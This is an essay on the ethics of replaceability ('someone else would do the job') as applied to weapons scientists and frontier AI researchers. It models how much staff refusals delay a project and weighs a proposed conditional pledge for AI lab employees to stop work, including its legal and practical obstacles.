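Anyone who accepts the first four statements has to accept the fifth. The philosopher William MacAskill explains the reasoning behind them in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). Sophie, a doctor working for a charity, saves ten lives a week. If she had turned down the job, a slightly less efficient doctor would have saved nine, so her taking it saves one extra life a week. The same subtraction applies to harm. MacAskill argues that a person can do good by working for an oil company if they cause no more pollution than whoever would otherwise have had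 the job, and give much of their salary to charity. He treats jobs with arms companies the same way, but not a career as a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

### George and the keener rival

The best-known case against this kind of reasoning comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams's "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George's poor health limits the jobs he can do, and the strain of his wife's having to work is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job would otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder.

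A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their effects on everyone's well-being, would tell George to take the job, since it would help his family and slow work on the weapons. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought it ignored the special responsibility that people have for their own actions but not for anyone else's, and he connected this idea with integrity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of his work was an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values and projects. George's opposition to chemical weapons is such a commitment, and a utilitarian weighs it as one preference among many.

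The philosopher Jonathan Glover replied that preserving one's integrity can do too much harm to other people. He discussed another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners but will free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Glover thought that a man who could not bring himself to shoot would be showing an admirable trait to excess, while a man who refused in order to preserve his integrity would be valuing his own virtue above nineteen lives. As MacAskill points out, Williams himself thought Jim should probably shoot, but he objected to how obvious utilitarians found this.

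George's case is less stark, because nobody can say how many people, if any, would die as a result of his rival's extra zeal. Integrity is a respectable reason to refuse if that number is small or unknown, but a poor one if it is large. Even then, integrity supports only a refusal to take part, and most of the scientists who signed public pledges also wanted to change something.

Williams did not think George could influence other chemists by refusing. George's choice was not public enough to set an example, and the others had probably made up their minds. Joseph Rotblat was in a similar position because security officers at Los Alamos made him hide his reason for leaving. The professors who refused SDI money published their refusal and asked colleagues to join them, so their choice was public in a way that George's and Rotblat's were not.

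### What the excuse leaves out

Glover was more willing than Williams to judge acts by their consequences, but he thought that "someone else will do it" often fails as a justification even by that standard. His 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take his place.

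Glover replied that the scientist had overlooked some effects of his choice. If he turned down the job, he could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not do. Colleagues who respected him would think slightly better of weapons research if he took part, and perhaps slightly worse of it if he refused on principle. An applicant who failed to get the job would not influence them this way. Refusing would also leave him free to campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

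He might instead take the job and do it badly, working just hard enough not to be fired. Glover doubted that people could keep up such a deception for years without becoming dishonest in other parts of their lives. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews from the Nazis. Few scientists who stay on a weapons project can claim to be doing anything similar, because most are trying to make it work.

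Glover admitted that these side effects do not always make refusing the better choice. A refusal by Bertrand Russell would have been news, but an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. A pledge partly solves the problem of obscurity, because thousands of little-known scientists can make news by refusing together.

One scientist's refusal may also encourage others to refuse. Glover described "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. For example, a small party that gains votes looks more likely to win, so it attracts more voters. He warned that nobody can say in advance how many people it takes to start a spiral, which makes it hard for early refusers to know whether they have achieved anything.

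He was less impressed by the question "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that a utilitarian asking it has to describe the scientist's situation fully, including the equally qualified rival who would otherwise take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist with such a rival took the job, and that would make no difference.

### Small shares of a large harm

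Some scientists excuse themselves by saying that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered this excuse with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village, where each steals a different villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The bandits then develop moral doubts, so the following week each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all 100 villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of it.

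The story does not refute a scientist's claim that a replacement would contribute exactly as much. If another bandit is ready to take the same beans, the villagers gain nothing when one bandit stays home.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither has left him worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. A scientist and a possible replacement are not exactly like the two shooters, since the replacement has not yet done anything. But if the wrong lies in what a group of people do together, each of them has a reason to find out whether the others would stop too.

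### Replacements are rarely perfect

The argument from replaceability depends on how easily an employer can find someone else, which varies from job to job. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours used a simple version of the argument in its early days, partly to defend taking jobs that might be harmful. It apologised for oversimplifying in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, or the next candidate may be much worse than its first choice. And if half of a great harm would happen anyway, the person who takes the job still adds the other half.

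Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between one worker and one replacement, because the replacement usually leaves a job that someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. If a bomb laboratory replaces a physicist with one from another bomb laboratory, the second laboratory is short of staff. If it takes a physicist from a hospital, the hospital is short of staff instead. A refusal can therefore have harmful effects that the refuser never sees, as well as beneficial ones.

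### How long would a refusal delay a project?

Suppose a company has 100 equally skilled staff and a project that would take them 24 months. Ten refuse at the start. The company immediately replaces five of them with people who are just as good, so it keeps 95% of its labour. Suppose also that the speed of the work is proportional to the square root of labour, because extra people duplicate one another's work and share the same computers. The project then runs at √0.95, or about 97.5%, of its original speed and takes 24 ÷ 0.975 = 24.6 months. The ten refusals have delayed it by about 0.6 months, or about two days per refuser.

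The table varies who refuses and how many of them the company can replace. The replacements are always people of average skill.

| Who refuses | Replaced | Labour left | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 average staff | All | 100% | 0 |
| 10 average staff | Half | 95% | 0.6 |
| 10 average staff | None | 90% | 1.3 |
| 10 staff who each do the work of three | Half | 79% | 3.0 |
| 10 staff who each do the work of three | None | 75% | 3.7 |
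| 40 average staff | Half | 80% | 2.8 |
| 40 average staff | None | 60% | 7.0 |

If the company replaces half of those who leave, losing 10 exceptional people delays the project slightly more than losing 40 average ones. Thousands of people signed the SDI boycott, but the work they withheld was worth less than 3% of the programme's budget, because few of them had skills that SDI needed.

The square root is an assumption, and it may overstate the importance of labour. It implies that staff would have to work four times as fast to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about five times as fast, and another group's model gives about eight. Those estimates would reduce the 0.6-month delay to about 0.5 and 0.4 months respectively. But the square-root model ignores the time it takes to recruit and train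 replacements, which would lengthen the delay.

Competition limits what refusers can achieve. Suppose a rival company is three months behind and nobody there refuses. If refusals delay the leader by 0.6 months, it still finishes first, and the world gets the technology 0.6 months later. If the leader loses ten exceptional people and cannot replace any of them, it finishes 3.7 months late, but the rival finishes only three months after the leader's original date. The refusals then delay the technology by three months, and a company whose staff had no objection finishes first. If the two companies had been level, the refusals would not have delayed the technology.

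A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated that the AI companies they distrusted were two to five months behind Anthropic and the other leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people at Elon Musk's xAI to take part.

### Stopping only if others do

A conditional pledge is meant for people who would stop work if enough others did, but cannot be sure that they will. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would stop only if at least 30 others did. Because none of them can be sure of the others, none stops. Now suppose they are offered a pledge to stop that takes effect only once 31 people have signed. No signer can end up stopping with fewer than 30 others, so all 40 can sign, and all 40 stop. They are no braver or more worried about the danger than before, but they now know that enough others will stop with them.

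The number has to be 31 because, with 30 signers, each would be joined by only 29 others. The pledge also fails if ten of the 40 never hear of it or do not trust the people running it, because the count then stops at 30 and everyone keeps working.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, proposes such a pledge for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers would stop for K months once N people at each company had signed. The author would first survey employees to find out which version, if any, they would accept.

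A low N is easier to reach, but 31 people could not noticeably slow a company with thousands of staff. A long K gives governments more time to act but is harder on signers. Even a large stoppage would cause little delay if it were short. In the model above, a company that lost 40 of its 100 staff for three months and replaced none of them would lose only 0.7 months of progress. The author hopes for some delay but also wants to show governments how urgent the problem is, and a stoppage would probably help more with the second aim.

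Because every company has to reach N signatures, the company with the most reluctant staff can hold up all the others. The author imagines the pledge's website showing totals of 27, 98 and 125 for three unnamed companies. If N were 31, the first company would be four signatures short, so the 223 signers at the other two would keep working.

Signers would see from the totals when a stoppage was near and could prepare. The public would also see how many researchers were willing to make sacrifices to slow AI down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helped establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need ways to coordinate. A published total could likewise make researchers' willingness to stop common knowledge.

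But a low number of signatures could discourage potential signers. The author suggests that even a failed pledge would strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act voluntarily. A legislator could just as easily conclude that the people who know AI best do not think the danger is serious enough to justify giving up a few months' pay.

### What could go wrong

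The organisers would have to check where signers worked, despite the risk of alerting their employers. Otherwise, pranksters could inflate the totals and trigger a stoppage that few real employees joined. Signers who changed jobs would also have to withdraw, or the totals would include people who no longer had work there to refuse.

After the pledge took effect, it would be hard to tell who was keeping it, because signers could still come to work as long as they worked only on safety, and much research advances both safety and capability. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that when Anthropic measured how much of its research computing power went to safety, it counted work as capability research if it advanced both equally. A researcher who wanted to appear to keep the pledge could count the same work as safety.

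Some signers might not stop work as promised. If 40 people sign and nine back out, each of the remaining 31 still has the 30 others they asked for. If a tenth backs out, each has only 29, and all of them have a reason to return to work. Publishing the names would discourage people from backing out, since colleagues would know who had broken a promise. The organisers could also raise the trigger from 31 signatures to 36. The stoppage could then survive five defections, but it would need five more signatures to start.

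A conditional pledge spares people the risk of being first, but an employer can still dismiss them. American labour law protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, even without a union, but it might not protect a stoppage over AI's danger to the public. Dismissed signers would lose any shares they had not yet earned, as Coxon did by resigning. Longtime employees who already own their shares would lose less money by refusing than recent recruits would.

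Foreign staff have more to lose. By one estimate, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. If a company dismissed workers on H-1B visas on the first day of a three-month stoppage, their 60 days to find a new sponsor would run out before the stoppage ended. Researchers at Chinese companies could face government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job. A pledge that left out Alibaba and DeepSeek would be easier to trigger, but those companies could catch up during the stoppage.

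American competition law is a further complication because it forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Companies that jointly promised to delay their models might break it. Workers who stop work together are exempt, but courts have limited that exemption when workers join forces with businesses. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. If people that senior signed a pledge to stop work, an opponent could describe it as an agreement between their companies. No court has ruled on such a pledge, so the size of the risk is unknown.

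### What is different about AI companies

Los Alamos had no American competitor, so a walkout there could have delayed the Allied bomb. A walkout at one AI company may delay only that company. The professors who refused SDI money could keep their salaries, whereas AI researchers would be refusing the work their employers pay them to do.

High pay makes refusing more expensive and attracts applicants for any job a refuser leaves. But a company probably wouldn't pay a researcher so much if the next candidate were nearly as good, so high pay is also evidence that some refusals would hurt the company. It also lets some researchers save enough to live without a salary for a few months.

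Unlike earlier employers, AI companies may soon be able to replace researchers with their own product. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (such as writing code and overseeing training) and research. Claude already does much of the engineering. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems.

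Research judgement is harder to replace, but Claude is improving at that too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Soni reported that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of it, and that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the work Anthropic measured. The company also said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

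We can apply the earlier model to these figures by treating 26% as AI's share of the labour, though this is only a rough reading of "led". If ten of 100 staff refuse and the company replaces half of them, it loses 5% of the 74% of labour that people supply, and the delay falls from 0.62 months to 0.46. If AI supplied 90% of the labour, the same refusal would delay a two-year project by about two days.

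This calculation assumes that the AI agents keep working as before when people leave. While agents still need direction, a researcher who supervises many of them might reduce a project's output more by leaving than one who works alone. A refusal could therefore do more damage for a time, even as AI did more of the research. But a company could reassign the agents to a colleague much faster than it could recruit another researcher, and the extra damage would disappear once agents could reliably supervise one another.

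*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article published in Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, argues that the Manhattan Project shows scientists have considerable influence and agency. That is probably still true of senior AI researchers, since Claude was not yet working without them in August. But Claude's estimated share of the research had risen from 1% to 26% in five months. The proposed pledge would need a survey, an ethics review and a secure website before anyone could sign, and by then its signers might be much easier to replace.
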